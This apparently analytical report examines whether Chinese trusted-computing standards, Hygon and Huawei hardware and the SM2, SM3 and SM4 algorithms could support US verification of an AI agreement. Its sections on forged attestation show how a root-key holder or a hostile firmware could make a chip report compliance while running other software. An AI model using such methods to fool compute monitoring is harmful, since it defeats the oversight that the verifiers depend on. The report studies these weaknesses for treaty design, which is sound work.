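# Chinese trusted computing standards and secure processors: could a US verifier rely on them?

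## How a chip proves what it runs, and who must be trusted

Trusted computing deals with how a machine can prove to someone at a distance which software it runs. The proof depends on a secret key inside a chip and on the honesty of the company that put the key there. American firms, chiefly Intel and AMD, make the best-known versions. China has developed its own national cryptographic algorithms and national standards for security modules (the TCM and the TPCM). Server processors from the Chinese firm Hygon support encrypted virtual machines, and Huawei's Ascend AI accelerators have boot security.

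If the United States and China agreed to limit some uses of AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying, and AI chips might provide some of it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the American policy research organisation RAND, describes chips that sign certificates about their own work, for instance that a certain trained model came from certain code and data. It lists these on-chip features as one of six possible layers of verification, along with others such as external monitoring devices and whistleblower programmes. In a Chinese data centre using Chinese chips, the signatures would trace back to a Chinese company. Whether the United States, as the Verifier (the party that checks a claim), could believe the certificates depends on how the signing works.

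### One attestation, step by step

An attestation is a chip's signed statement about its identity and the software it has loaded. AMD's Secure Encrypted Virtualization (SEV) is a convenient example because AMD publishes the specifications and Hygon derived its own technology, China Secure Virtualization (CSV), from SEV. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), a primer on the current version of SEV, describes the whole attestation sequence.

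A customer rents a virtual machine in someone else's data centre. Ordinarily the hypervisor, the host software that runs the virtual machines, can read everything in their memory. SEV gives the customer a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the processor that protects code and data from the machine's owner and operating system. SEV protects a whole virtual machine, called a confidential virtual machine, and the processor encrypts its memory with a key that the host never gets. Before sending secrets to the virtual machine, the customer wants proof that it is what the cloud company claims.

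During manufacture, AMD fuses secret values into each chip. The chip also contains a secure processor, a small separate core that has its own firmware and starts before the main cores. The main cores cannot read its contents. The secure processor uses a one-way function to derive a signing key from the fused secrets and the firmware version numbers, so two chips never share a key, and a chip gets a new one after a firmware update. AMD issues a certificate for the matching public key. An intermediate AMD key, one per product family, signs that certificate, and AMD's root key signs the intermediate key's certificate. These signatures form the certificate chain. The root key is a root of trust, which is a component or key that the Verifier must trust without further proof if the rest is to hold.

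A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software, recorded before the software runs. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if even one byte of the input changes. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), a reference document of the Internet Engineering Task Force, gives an example in which code in read-only memory measures the bootloader before starting it, and the bootloader then does the same for the operating system kernel. Nothing measures the read-only code, so the Verifier has to rely on claims about it from an "endorser", usually the hardware vendor.

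In AMD's design the secure processor does the measuring, one page of memory at a time. For an ordinary page the running digest $d$ grows like this:

$$d_i = \text{SHA-384}\big(d_{i-1},\ \text{SHA-384}(p_i),\ a_i,\ t_i,\ v_i\big)$$

Here $p_i$ is the content of the page, $a_i$ its address, $t_i$ its type and $v_i$ its access permissions. Since each digest depends on the one before, loading the same pages in another order or at other addresses gives a different final value. In a typical launch, that value covers the virtual machine's firmware, Linux kernel, kernel command line, initial file system and starting processor state. It does not cover anything the machine later loads from disk or downloads.

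The Verifier now sends a nonce, a random number it has not used before. The virtual machine passes it to the secure processor, which copies it into a 64-byte field of the report. Without the nonce, a cheater could record a report while the machine was complying and replay it later. The same field can also tie the report to an encryption key. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) shows why this matters: a client can receive a valid attestation from one machine while its data go to another. Gu, Chen and colleagues built their remedy on a real Hygon CSV server, so a version of this procedure with a Chinese root of trust already works in practice.

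The secure processor then signs its reply, a report of about one kilobyte. It contains the measurement, the nonce, the chip's identifier, the firmware versions, and settings such as whether debugging is off.

The Verifier fetches the certificates from AMD's server and confirms that the root certificate matches a copy it already holds. It follows the signatures down to the chip's key, checks AMD's revocation list, and verifies the signature on the report. It then checks that the nonce is right, the firmware is recent enough, and the measurement equals the expected one. To get the expected measurement, it must compute the hash from software it trusts. This requires a build that is reproducible byte for byte, because even a different timestamp in one program would change the hash.

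### What the signature proves, and what it assumes

If every check passes, the Verifier can conclude that a particular set of bytes was loaded into the machine at launch, under particular firmware, on hardware whose key AMD certified. The checks don't show whether the code is trustworthy, since a program with a backdoor can also pass attestation, or whether someone broke into the machine after launch.

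Even this modest conclusion requires the maker to have issued certificates only for keys inside genuine chips, kept its root key secret, and signed no firmware that falsifies reports. The firmware computes the measurement and fills in the report, so a version written to insert the expected hash, whatever the machine had loaded, would produce reports that look flawless. Asad and colleagues add that the silicon must contain no backdoors.

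Computer scientists usually treat the security of the chip and its keys as a premise. *TrustMee* (2026), a design for checking attestation evidence from different kinds of hardware, explicitly assumes that nobody can make a trusted execution environment (TEE) sign false measurements and that the key infrastructure behind the hardware is secure. These assumptions are reasonable for most commercial purposes.

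Attestation has failed even without bad faith on the maker's part. Asad and colleagues report that M. Shen and Y. Qin, in work published in 2026, used software alone to extract the secret from which the signing keys derive on AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors. They combined a flaw in how the boot code decrypts firmware with missing write protection on the fuses, which let them forge reports for any firmware version on the affected chips. AMD patched the entry point. A chip's maker can build in the access that makes forgery easy, without needing the series of bugs an outsider does.

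In *Two-Way Confidential VMs (2cVM)*, Thijsman, Sebrechts and colleagues (2026) divide attestation into four levels: the chip, its firmware, the operating system kernel, and the remaining software. They argue that a Verifier who doesn't trust the cloud provider must be able to reconstruct the attestation chain and check each link, which calls for open formats and preferably open source code. If the source is published, outsiders can compile the upper three levels themselves and compare hashes, but they can't check the chip this way because there is nothing to compile. Firmware is hard to check even when its source is public because, as Baker and colleagues point out, it attests to itself, and a malicious version might hide its own changes.

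### A program certified as a chip

Suppose an agreement requires a data centre to run only an approved software image, whose hash H both governments know, and the holder of a chip maker's root key wants to deceive the Verifier. An engineer writes a program that generates a key pair on an ordinary laptop. The maker then issues a certificate stating that the public key belongs to chip number 4071, running the latest firmware, although no such chip exists. When the Verifier sends a fresh nonce N, the program signs a report containing H and N and sends it back.

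| The Verifier's check | What the other side supplies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The root certificate matches the known copy | The maker's real root certificate | Pass |
| The chain from root to chip key is valid | A properly signed certificate for the key on the laptop | Pass |
| The chip is not on the revocation list | A list that the maker runs, without number 4071 on it | Pass |
| The signature on the report is valid | A signature made with the certified key | Pass |
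| The nonce is the one just sent | N, copied from the challenge | Pass |
| The measurement is the expected one | H, copied from the agreed record | Pass |

The data centre's operators can meanwhile run whatever they like. Nobody has broken any cryptography, so longer keys or a better hash function would not help. The proof depends on a particular key existing only inside a particular chip, and the Verifier has no evidence of that except the maker's word.

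The arrangement is fairly close to normal commercial practice. AMD offers cloud providers an alternative type of signing key. AMD keeps the seeds for these keys, and their certificates carry no chip identifier. Customers accept this because they trust AMD.

An inspector could defeat the laptop by standing next to the server, cutting its network connection and challenging it there. But the maker could then load a real chip with firmware that gives false reports, and all six checks would pass again.

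### The cloud setting and the treaty setting

Engineers designed confidential computing for commercial customers who distrust their cloud company, or at least its hypervisor and staff, but trust the chip maker. AMD's designers assume that the hypervisor can read and write the host's memory, rearrange the tables that map it, and pause or copy the virtual machine, and the customer relies on AMD for protection against all of this. Asad and colleagues write that such a deployment "trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one". That trade makes sense when the chip maker and the cloud company are separate firms, and the chip maker would gain little from helping one cloud company cheat its customers.

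Concentrating trust in the chip maker looks much worse under a treaty, because the chip maker may be working against the Verifier. Baker and colleagues consider cases in which a government organises hardware designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude against the Verifier. In the cloud, the software's owner asks for the attestation and wants a truthful answer, but under a treaty the people who wrote the software and run it may have something to hide. Even if the Verifier believes Hygon and Huawei are honest, the inspected state could compel them to cheat, and nobody outside would find out.

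The cloud model also requires the customer to trust whoever houses the machine not to attack the hardware with probes and soldering irons. Asad and colleagues cite three recent attacks, TEE.fail, Battering RAM and BadRAM, in which researchers tapped the memory bus or made different addresses point to the same memory, and they say the design is not meant to resist such attacks. An inspected state houses its own machines for years and has national laboratories that could help attack them. An American chip in a Chinese data centre would therefore also give the United States imperfect evidence, though its maker would be on the Verifier's side.

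According to Baker and colleagues, security researchers often treat the factory as untrusted but less often the designer, and several of the computer security experts they interviewed said that the treaty scenarios differ from their usual threat models. An untrusted designer might mishandle key generation, abuse its authority to sign firmware updates, or publish false reference measurements. It might also misstate a chip's speed, which matters if the Verifier is counting operations. Baker and colleagues think extensive disclosure of designs and physical examination of the chips may solve these problems. But without a major effort, they expect the on-chip mechanisms in today's hardware, from any country, to have flaws that the chips' owners can exploit and nobody can repair.

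### Parallel roots of trust

China's own algorithms, module standards and processors give it a parallel root of trust, a second set of root keys that does the same job as the American ones but under another government. The form of the evidence is not much of an obstacle. Birkholz and colleagues, who wrote the common vocabulary for remote attestation, include employees of Intel and Huawei, and Gu and colleagues list Hygon's CSV beside the AMD, Intel and Arm technologies as hardware support for the same model. An American inspector could in principle confirm that every signature in a Hygon report is valid, but the chain of signatures would still end at a foreign vendor's key.

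A Chinese inspector in an American data centre would face the same difficulty. The inspector would receive reports signed under an American vendor's root, and the US government might ask that vendor for a certificate like the one on the laptop. Putting American chips in both countries would not easily solve the problem, because China would then have to worry about hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. Baker and colleagues raise this danger for monitoring devices, and it applies at least as well to the processors themselves.

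As long as Chinese data centres bought most of their AI chips from Nvidia, the United States could at least expect an American company at the top of the chain. But Nvidia's share is falling quickly. In 2025 Nvidia shipped about 2.2 million of the roughly 4 million AI accelerator cards sold in China, or 55%, against 41% for Chinese vendors, according to figures from the market research firm IDC in The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. For the first half of 2026, IDC put Nvidia at 34%, as reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, to 678,000, while Huawei's rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000, or 28% of the market. Alibaba's chip unit T-Head had 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%. The shift is due partly to US export controls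 and partly to Beijing's pressure on agencies and companies to buy domestic chips, as Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of local market* (2026) describes.

These are shares of new units, so they are weak evidence of which chips do the work that an AI agreement would cover. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, reports that the domestic share is above half but that Nvidia still leads in training the most advanced models. The Nvidia cards that Chinese firms bought in earlier years will also remain, so for some time an inspector in China would probably have to deal with both American-rooted and Chinese-rooted chips.

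## SM2, SM3 and SM4: the algorithms and the public evidence on their strength

American chips compute and sign their attestations with algorithms that the US government has standardised, such as SHA-384. Chinese hardware can instead use China's national algorithms: SM3 to compute the measurement, SM2 to sign the report, and SM4 to encrypt memory and stored data. A Verifier that accepts such a report relies on the inspected state's cryptographers as well as on the chip maker's honesty. All three algorithms are public, however, so anyone can look for weaknesses in them.

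### SM4, the block cipher

A block cipher scrambles data in blocks of a fixed size under a secret key. China at first kept the design of SM4 secret, then released it in January 2006, under the name SMS4, as the cipher for its wireless network standard. It encrypts 128 bits at a time with a 128-bit key. The block splits into four 32-bit words, $X_0$ to $X_3$, and each of 32 rounds computes one new word:

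$$X_{i+4} = X_i \oplus T(X_{i+1} \oplus X_{i+2} \oplus X_{i+3} \oplus K_i)$$

Here $\oplus$ is the bitwise exclusive or, and $K_i$ is a 32-bit round key derived from the main key. The function $T$ replaces each of the four bytes of its input with another from a fixed table, then mixes the result with rotated copies of itself. The last four words, in reverse order, are the ciphertext. Applying the same exclusive or twice cancels it, so the receiver can recover $X_i$ from the four words that follow it. The receiver decrypts by running the same procedure with the round keys in reverse order.

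SM4's 32 rounds are less than they sound, because each changes only a quarter of the block, while a round of AES, the American standard cipher, changes all of it. *A Lightweight ISA Extension for AES and SM4* (2020), which proposes processor instructions to speed up both ciphers, groups SM4's rounds into eight full rounds of four steps each. AES with a 128-bit key has ten rounds.

### SM3, the hash function

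SM3 turns a message of any length into a 256-bit hash. Its chief designer, Xiaoyun Wang, had earlier led the collision attacks that discredited the older hash functions MD5 and SHA-1. The function takes in 512 bits at a time, as sixteen 32-bit words $W_0$ to $W_{15}$, and stretches them to 68 words:

$$W_i = P\big(W_{i-16} \oplus W_{i-9} \oplus (W_{i-3} \lll 15)\big) \oplus (W_{i-13} \lll 7) \oplus W_{i-6}$$

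$$P(X) = X \oplus (X \lll 15) \oplus (X \lll 23)$$

The symbol $\lll$ means rotating a word's bits to the left. SM3 then forms 64 further words, $W'_i = W_i \oplus W_{i+4}$. Each of its 64 steps feeds one $W_i$ and one $W'_i$ into a state of eight words, computes new values for two of the eight, and moves the other six along.

SM3 and SHA-256 have the same block size, output length, number of steps and eight-word state, but SM3 takes in two message words per step and SHA-256 takes in one. The second word ought to make SM3 harder to attack. However, SM3 expands the message using only rotations and exclusive ors, so an attacker who changes a few message bits can predict exactly which expanded words will change. SHA-256 uses ordinary addition in its expansion, and the carries prevent such exact prediction. Mendel, Nad and Schläffer (2013), in *Finding Collisions for Round-Reduced SM3*, report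 that SM3's predictability made it easier to find a starting point for their attack than with SHA-256.

A Verifier relies on different properties of the hash depending on who writes the approved software. If American engineers write it, a cheater has to find a second program with the same hash as theirs, which takes about $2^{256}$ attempts by brute force. If Chinese engineers write it, they could prepare an honest and a dishonest version together, adjust both until the hashes match, submit the honest one for review and run the other. Finding such a pair, called a collision, takes about $2^{128}$ attempts by brute force. An agreement that lets the inspected state supply the software therefore depends on SM3's resistance to collisions.

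### SM2 signatures

SM2 is a set of public-key algorithms that work with points on an elliptic curve, $y^2 = x^3 + ax + b$, whose coordinates are whole numbers modulo a 256-bit prime $p$. Points on the curve can be added together, and adding $k$ copies of a fixed point $G$ gives the point $kG$. Computing $kG$ from $k$ is fast, but recovering $k$ from $kG$ is the discrete logarithm problem, and the best published general method for solving it takes about $2^{128}$ steps on a curve of this size.

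The signer has a private key $d$ and publishes $P = dG$. To sign a message, the signer computes $e$, the SM3 hash of the message together with some data about the signer's identity and public key. It then picks a random number $k$, which cryptographers also call a nonce, although this one has to stay secret, unlike the challenge that a Verifier sends to a chip. With $x_1$ as the first coordinate of $kG$, and $n$ as the number of distinct multiples of $G$, the signature is the pair

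$$r = e + x_1 \bmod n, \qquad s = (1+d)^{-1}(k - rd) \bmod n$$

The Verifier knows $r$, $s$, $e$ and $P$, and computes $sG + (r+s)P$. For a genuine signature this is $kG$, because

$$sG + (r+s)P = \big(s + (r+s)d\big)G = \big((1+d)s + rd\big)G = (k - rd + rd)G = kG$$

The Verifier takes the first coordinate of the result, adds $e$, and checks that the sum equals $r$ modulo $n$.

As an example with small numbers, let $n = 19$, $d = 5$ and $k = 3$, and suppose $r = 8$. Then $k - rd = -37$, which is 1 modulo 19, and the inverse of $1 + d = 6$ is 16, so $s = 16$. The Verifier's point is $G$ times $16 + (8 + 16) \times 5 = 136$, which is 3 modulo 19, the value of $k$.

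Rearranging the formula for $s$ gives

$$d = \frac{k - s}{r + s} \bmod n$$

so anyone who learns $k$ for a single signature can compute the private key. In the example, $(3-16)/(8+16)$ is 5 modulo 19. Using the same $k$ for two different signatures is just as bad, since the two equations together give away $d$. ECDSA, the American counterpart, has the same weakness.

### How far published attacks reach

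Cryptographers test a hash function or cipher by attacking versions of it with fewer rounds. An attack counts if it needs less work than brute force, even if no computer could carry it out. The safety margin is the difference in rounds between the full algorithm and the longest version anyone has successfully attacked.

Mendel and colleagues produced an actual collision for SM3 cut down to 20 of its 64 steps. Their program took less than an hour on a 72-machine cluster to work out how the differences between two messages should spread and cancel, then a few seconds to find the messages. They also found a collision for 24 steps by letting the attacker choose two different starting states, but the standard fixes the starting state.

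Preimage attacks, which work back from a hash to a message, have reached more steps, though only in theory. *Preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on step-reduced SM3 hash function* (Wang and Shen, 2013) presents an attack on 30 steps with a complexity of $2^{251.1}$; its results for 31 and 32 steps again assume the attacker can choose the starting state. *Improved preimage and pseudo-collision attacks on SM3 hash function* (Zou and Dong, 2018) gives a true preimage attack on 32 steps with a complexity of $2^{254.5}$, about three times faster than brute force.

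The attack that covers the most steps of SM3 is a distinguisher, which tells part of the function apart from a random one but does not let an attacker forge anything. *Improved boomerang attacks on SM3* (Bai, Yu and colleagues, 2013) gives a complexity of $2^{93}$ for 37 steps. The journal version, *Improved boomerang attacks on round-reduced SM3 and keyed permutation of BLAKE-256* (2015), gives the same complexities for 34, 35 and 36 steps but $2^{192}$ for 37. The later figure is the better one to cite, because citing $2^{93}$ makes SM3 look much weaker than the researchers who attacked it think it is.

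*Linear and Differential Cryptanalysis of Reduced SMS4 Block Cipher* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2008) presents two attacks on 22 of SM4's 32 rounds. One needs the encryptions of $2^{118}$ blocks chosen by the attacker, and even then is only about five times faster than trying every key. *Improved Linear Attacks on the Chinese Block Cipher Standard* (Liu and Chen, 2013) improves earlier attacks on 23 rounds by using a statistical relation across 19 rounds with a bias of $2^{-62.27}$. The data needed grow roughly with one over the square of the bias, so the attacker must know the encryptions of about $2^{124}$ of the $2^{128}$ possible blocks, or somewhat fewer with a refinement described in the paper. Li and Sun (2025) found that an earlier 19-round pattern of differences, although optimal by the usual measure, would make an attack slower than brute force, and they used an automated search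 to find more useful patterns.

Researchers have published more attacks on SHA-256 recently. *The First Practical Collision for 31-Step SHA-256* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a collision computed in 1.2 hours with 64 threads. In February 2026, *Collision Attacks on SHA-256 up to 37 Steps with Improved Trail Search* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) increased the number of steps attacked for the first time in twelve years. By June, *Pushing Collision Attacks on SHA-2 to 39 Steps* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) had reached 38 steps of SHA-256 (the 39 in the title refers to SHA-512) and reduced the complexity of the 36-step attack to $2^{58.1}$, which is low enough to be practical. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended preimage attacks to 47 steps.

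| Algorithm | Attack | Reach | Cost | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SM3 | Collision | 20 of 64 steps | Carried out | Mendel and colleagues |
| SM3 | Preimage | 32 of 64 steps | $2^{254.5}$ | Zou and Dong |
| SM3 | Distinguisher | 37 of 64 steps | $2^{192}$ | Bai and colleagues |
| SHA-256 | Collision | 31 of 64 steps | Carried out | Li and colleagues (2025) |
| SHA-256 | Collision | 38 of 64 steps | $2^{104.3}$ | Li and colleagues (2026) |
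| SHA-256 | Preimage | 47 of 64 steps | Below $2^{256}$ | Guo and colleagues |
| SM4 | Differential | 22 of 32 rounds | $2^{125.7}$ | Kim and colleagues |
| SM4 | Linear | 23 of 32 rounds | Around $2^{124}$ known blocks | Liu and Chen |

On these numbers SM3 has a wider margin than SHA-256. Part of the gap is probably real, because in 2013 the team that reached 20 steps of SM3 had a practical collision for 28 steps of SHA-256, using much the same tools. The rest may be because SM3 has been studied less. Mendel and colleagues noted in 2013 that it had received little analysis compared with other standard hash functions. The SHA-256 record did not change from 2013 until better search programs extended it by seven steps within a few months, and the SM3 collision in the table predates those programs. Later work, especially in Chinese, may also go further than the table shows, so the SM3 and SM4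 rows are best read as the minimum that attacks have achieved.

Some of the scrutiny came from outside China. Mendel and colleagues worked in Austria, and a Korean team wrote the 2008 attacks on SM4. Most of the other papers on SM3 and SM4 come from Chinese universities, and Xiaoyun Wang, who designed SM3, co-authored the 37-step distinguisher on it. Anyone can check a published attack, so an American agency wary of analysis from the inspected state would only need to worry about attacks that their finders kept secret. The research is also hard to divide by country. Chinese institutions produced most of the recent SHA-256 results too, and one researcher, Gaoli Wang, worked on the SM3 distinguisher, the 30-step preimage attack and the practical SHA-256 collision. The people best placed to apply the new tools to SM3 already know it well.

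None of these attacks comes close to breaking the full algorithms. The open literature contains no good reason for a Verifier to reject a measurement because it uses SM3, or to fear that somebody will break SM4 to read encrypted data.

### Where the SM2 curve came from

Unlike SM3 and SM4, which are built from repeated rounds, SM2 depends on how hard it is to solve the discrete logarithm problem on one elliptic curve, which a Chinese government office published in 2010. The curve has the form $y^2 = x^3 - 3x + b$, where $b$ is a 256-bit number that begins 28E9FA9E in hexadecimal. The office did not explain how it chose $b$.

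Bernstein, Chou and colleagues, in *How to manipulate curve standards*, name the SM2 curve as one of two standard curves that came without any justification; the other is French. Their paper is a satire with real computations, written as advice to an agency that wants to plant a weak curve. It supposes that the agency secretly knows of a weakness affecting a small share of curves. Users check a new curve only against publicly known attacks. In an experiment with a slightly smaller prime, about one random curve in 111 passed the standard checks, so on a 256-bit prime the agency would still have well over $2^{240}$ passing curves to choose from. It could search these until it found one with the secret weakness.

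To show how easy this is, the team used a recognizable pattern as a stand-in for the weakness. They set $b$ to the hexadecimal string "5AFEBADA55ECC", repeated, and kept adding one until the curve passed every public check. This took 1,131 increments and 78 minutes on a single processor core, and left nearly all of the pattern intact.

*Rigidity*, a page on the SafeCurves website, sorts methods of generating curves into four levels by how much freedom they leave the author. SM2's curve isn't in the table, but it fits the definition of the level given to the French curve.

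| Level | What the author explains | Example | Rarest weakness the author could aim for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rigid | Every choice | Curve25519 | Almost none, since only the stated criteria can vary |
| Somewhat rigid | Nearly every choice | Brainpool P-256 | About one curve in a million |
| Manipulatable | The procedure, but not a large random seed | NIST P-256 | About one in a billion, or rarer with more computing |
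| Trivially manipulatable | Nothing about the constant | French FRP256v1; by the same test, SM2 | A single curve, if the author can compute it |

Bernstein and colleagues made the estimate for Brainpool, a German consortium's set of curves. The consortium derived the curves' constants from the digits of π and e, but a designer using this method can still try different hash functions, seed lengths and famous numbers until one combination gives the desired result.

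The American curve, P-256, raises a similar concern to the Chinese one. The National Security Agency (NSA) produced it, and its constant comes from putting a seed beginning c49d3608 through the hash function SHA-1. Nobody has explained the seed. The hash stops the curve's designer from picking a constant first and working back to a seed, but not from trying seeds until one gives a convenient constant. Standards documents called such curves "verifiably random", but Bernstein and colleagues, publishing as the BADA55 Research Team, point out that the check shows only that someone computed a hash. In seven hours on 41 graphics cards, they found a seed, for a different hash function, that gives a constant beginning BADA55EC, which happens by chance once in $2^{32}$ tries. The resulting curve also passed the public security checks. P-384, the curve AMD's processors use to sign their attestation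 reports, has an unexplained seed too, and SafeCurves rates it the same as P-256.

All this depends on there being an unpublished weakness. SafeCurves itself says there is no basis for guessing whether a particular curve is more vulnerable to an unknown attack than a random one. The SM2 curve passes the standard public checks, and after sixteen years no one has published a way to break it faster than other curves of its size.

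Defenders of SM2 can also reply that China relies on it too. Chinese rules push banks, government offices and operators of critical infrastructure towards the national algorithms, so a weakness planted in SM2 would expose China as well. This argument is stronger against a planted weak curve than against some other kinds of trapdoor. In Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator that NIST standardised in 2006, whoever chose the constants could hold a secret number that predicts the output, and a rival who knew about the trapdoor couldn't use it without that number. A weak curve has no such secret, at least in any form that Bernstein and colleagues consider, so any foreign mathematician who found the weakness could exploit it. A government that planted one would be relying on nobody abroad finding it.

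The reply has limits, though. Chinese law reserves "core" and "common" cryptography for state secrets, but SM2 belongs to a separate commercial class. A security service might accept some risk to commercial users in order to read their traffic. The same defence also applies to P-256, which the NSA approved for protecting American classified information, but the cryptographer Bruce Schneier still wrote in September 2013 that he no longer trusted the constants. On balance, a planted weakness seems unlikely in either curve, though it would have been somewhat easier to arrange in SM2.

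Whether the SM2 curve is weak has limited importance for a treaty, because chip reports can be forged without breaking it. Someone who could solve discrete logarithms on the curve could compute any chip's private key from its public key and forge its reports, but the holder of the maker's root key can already produce false reports by certifying a key on a laptop. China would gain from a weak curve mainly where another party held the SM2 keys, for example if American inspectors used SM2 to encrypt their own messages, or if both governments signed a shared record with it. In those cases, the two sides could easily protect themselves by agreeing on a fully rigid curve or requiring two signatures on different curves.

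### When the code is at fault

Even a sound algorithm can be implemented incorrectly. GitHub's advisory *SM2-PKE has 32-bit Biased Nonce Vulnerability* (2026), published in January 2026, described a mistake in the SM2 encryption code of an open-source Rust library that affected only pre-release versions.

To encrypt with SM2, the sender picks a secret random $k$, sends $kG$ unencrypted, and encrypts the message with a key stream computed from $kP$, where $P$ is the recipient's public key. The number $k$ should have 256 random bits. The library's programmers passed the length in bytes, 32, to a function that expected a length in bits, so every $k$ was below $2^{32}$.

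An attacker could feasibly try all four billion values, but a method called baby-step giant-step is quicker. Every possible $k$ equals $65{,}536\,i + j$ for some whole numbers $i$ and $j$ below 65,536 ($2^{16}$). The attacker first makes a table of $jG$ for every possible $j$, then subtracts $65{,}536\,iG$ from the intercepted point $kG$ for $i = 0, 1, 2$ and so on, until the result appears in the table. In the advisory's demonstration, $k$ was 3,394,186,617. The match came at $i = 51{,}791$ and $j = 11{,}641$, after about 117,000 steps, and the program finished in about 16 seconds on an Apple M3 processor. The attacker then computes $kP$ from the public key and reads the message. The same method would need about $2^{128}$ steps against a proper 256-bit $k$.

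The error was in encryption, and the advisory reports no such fault in signatures, where it would have done more damage. A Verifier recovers $kG$ when checking a signature, so anyone with one signed report could find a 32-bit $k$ in the same way, use the formula for $d$ to compute the private key, and then impersonate the chip.

The faulty line was added to the library in September 2024. Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent, who credit both their own team and an automated bug-finding tool, reported it more than a year later. They could find it because the source code is public. With a closed chip, the Verifier sees only finished signatures, which would all verify correctly. A deliberate flaw could also be subtler than the use of a 32-bit number. A maker could have the chip compute each $k$ by applying a good hash function to a counter and a secret constant. The values would look random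 to everyone else, but anyone who knew the constant could work out any chip's private key from a single report from that chip.

Well-written code can also leak keys through the processor it runs on. *MemJam* (Moghimi, Eisenbarth and Sunar, 2017) describes an attack that recovered SM4 keys from Intel's own cryptographic library, although Intel had protected that code against the usual timing attacks. A spy program shares a processor core with the encryption and keeps writing to chosen memory addresses. If the encryption reads an address that ends in the same 12 bits, the processor briefly delays the read because it initially compares only those bits. By timing many encryptions, the spy program learns which entries of SM4's byte table the code looked up and works out the key. The same attack worked on AES, so it isn't evidence of a weakness particular to SM4. But it matters for verification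 because an inspected state can usually run a spy program alongside any other program in its own data centres.

Foreign developers had trouble getting started on implementing SM2. Crypto++'s *SM2*, notes by the developers of an open-source C++ library, lists documents they couldn't obtain, documents available only in Chinese, an incomplete English draft, and a Chinese reference program whose own tests produced "a bunch of failures". They ended up reading the source code to find out what the standard required.

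### International standards and quantum computers

Documentation has improved since then because all three algorithms are now in international standards. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) added SM2 signatures and SM3 to its standards in 2018 and SM4 in 2021. A 2021 document in the Internet Engineering Task Force's series describes how to use them in TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic. An American Verifier can write its own checking software from an English text and test it against published examples. But ISO's adoption doesn't explain where $b$ came from, and the US standards agency NIST has not approved the algorithms for federal use.

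A large enough quantum computer would break SM2. Shor's algorithm finds discrete logarithms on any elliptic curve, so it would also break P-256 and Curve25519, and the provenance of SM2's constants would no longer matter. SM3 and SM4 are much less exposed. Grover's algorithm would cut the search for an SM4 key from $2^{128}$ trials to about $2^{64}$, but those trials have to run largely one after another, which makes the attack very slow. If that security margin ever looked too small, AES users could move to 256-bit keys, but SM4 supports only 128-bit keys.

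Attestation is in some ways less vulnerable to quantum computers than encryption. An eavesdropper can record encrypted traffic now and decrypt it years later, whereas a signature on a fresh challenge has to remain secure only until the Verifier has checked it. But if old chips are still in use when a quantum computer can break their signatures, its owner could compute the chip maker's root key from the public certificate and forge reports. An inspected state with such a computer could also forge reports from American chips if they still used elliptic-curve signatures.

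The United States and China are preparing replacements separately. NIST published its first post-quantum standards in August 2024. The Chinese Association for Cryptologic Research ran a competition whose winners, announced in January 2020, included the lattice-based schemes Aigis and LAC. In February 2025, China's Institute of Commercial Cryptography Standards invited proposals from around the world for new public-key algorithms, hash functions and block ciphers. The open call gives foreign cryptographers a chance they never had with SM2, to examine candidates and ask about their constants before China adopts them. However, processors already in data centres will keep relying on SM2 for as long as they run if their permanent boot code can check only SM2 signatures.

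## TCM and TPCM: China's trusted computing standards and the state bodies behind them

AMD's attestations come from a secure processor built into the main chip. An older arrangement keeps the keys and measurements in a separate module on the motherboard. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium founded by American companies, writes the international standard for such a module, the TPM (Trusted Platform Module). China has its own standards for two modules. The TCM (Trusted Cryptography Module) performs the same functions as a TPM but uses Chinese algorithms. The TPCM (Trusted Platform Control Module) also initiates measurements of the host computer and can shut it down. An inspector in a Chinese data centre might receive reports from either module, sometimes on servers that also run encrypted virtual machines.

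### Why China wanted its own module

The first TPM to spread around the world was version 1.2, which the Trusted Computing Group dates to 2003. It used the American-designed algorithms RSA and SHA-1, and Chinese rules largely excluded foreign encryption chips. Li and Liu (2015) explained these rules in *Introduction to the Commercial Cryptography Scheme in China*, a presentation for the security testing laboratory atsec China. Any product whose core function was cryptography, such as a TPM chip, needed a certificate from the state's commercial cryptography office, and nobody could lawfully sell or use a foreign encryption product. Server manuals still show the effects. Lenovo's *Enable TPM/TCM* tells customers in mainland China that their server has no integrated TPM, although they can add a TPM or TCM card.

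Chinese strategists also wanted to depend less on foreign suppliers. *TC Assurance Architecture for Cybersecurity Infrastructure Based on Active Defense* (2016), published in a Chinese engineering journal, called for independent innovation and locally developed security systems. An American Verifier is wary of a Chinese module for much the same reason.

The TPM was also criticized on technical grounds because it only responds to commands. Software on the main processor measures each program and sends the module a hash, and the module records whatever it receives. The Chinese patent *Trusted computing platform of a computing and protection parallel double-system structure*, listed on Patsnap, describes the TPM as an external device whose security depends completely on the host. A TCM has the same limitation, so Chinese engineers went on to design the TPCM.

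### From the 2007 specification to the current standards

The state cryptography office issued its first specification in 2007. O'Reilly's *Trusted Computing* translates the specification's title as *Technical Specification of Cryptographic Support Platform for Trusted Computing*. Industry standards (prefix GM/T) and national standards (prefix GB/T) followed.

| Standard | Subject | First edition | Current edition |
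|---|---|---|---|
| GM/T 0011 | The trusted computing platform as a whole | November 2012 | December 2023, in force June 2024 |
| GM/T 0012 | The commands a TCM obeys | 2012 | December 2020, in force July 2021 |
| GB/T 29829 | National standard for the platform and the TCM | 2013 | April 2022, in force November 2022 |
| GB/T 40650 | The TPCM | October 2021 | The same, in force May 2022 |

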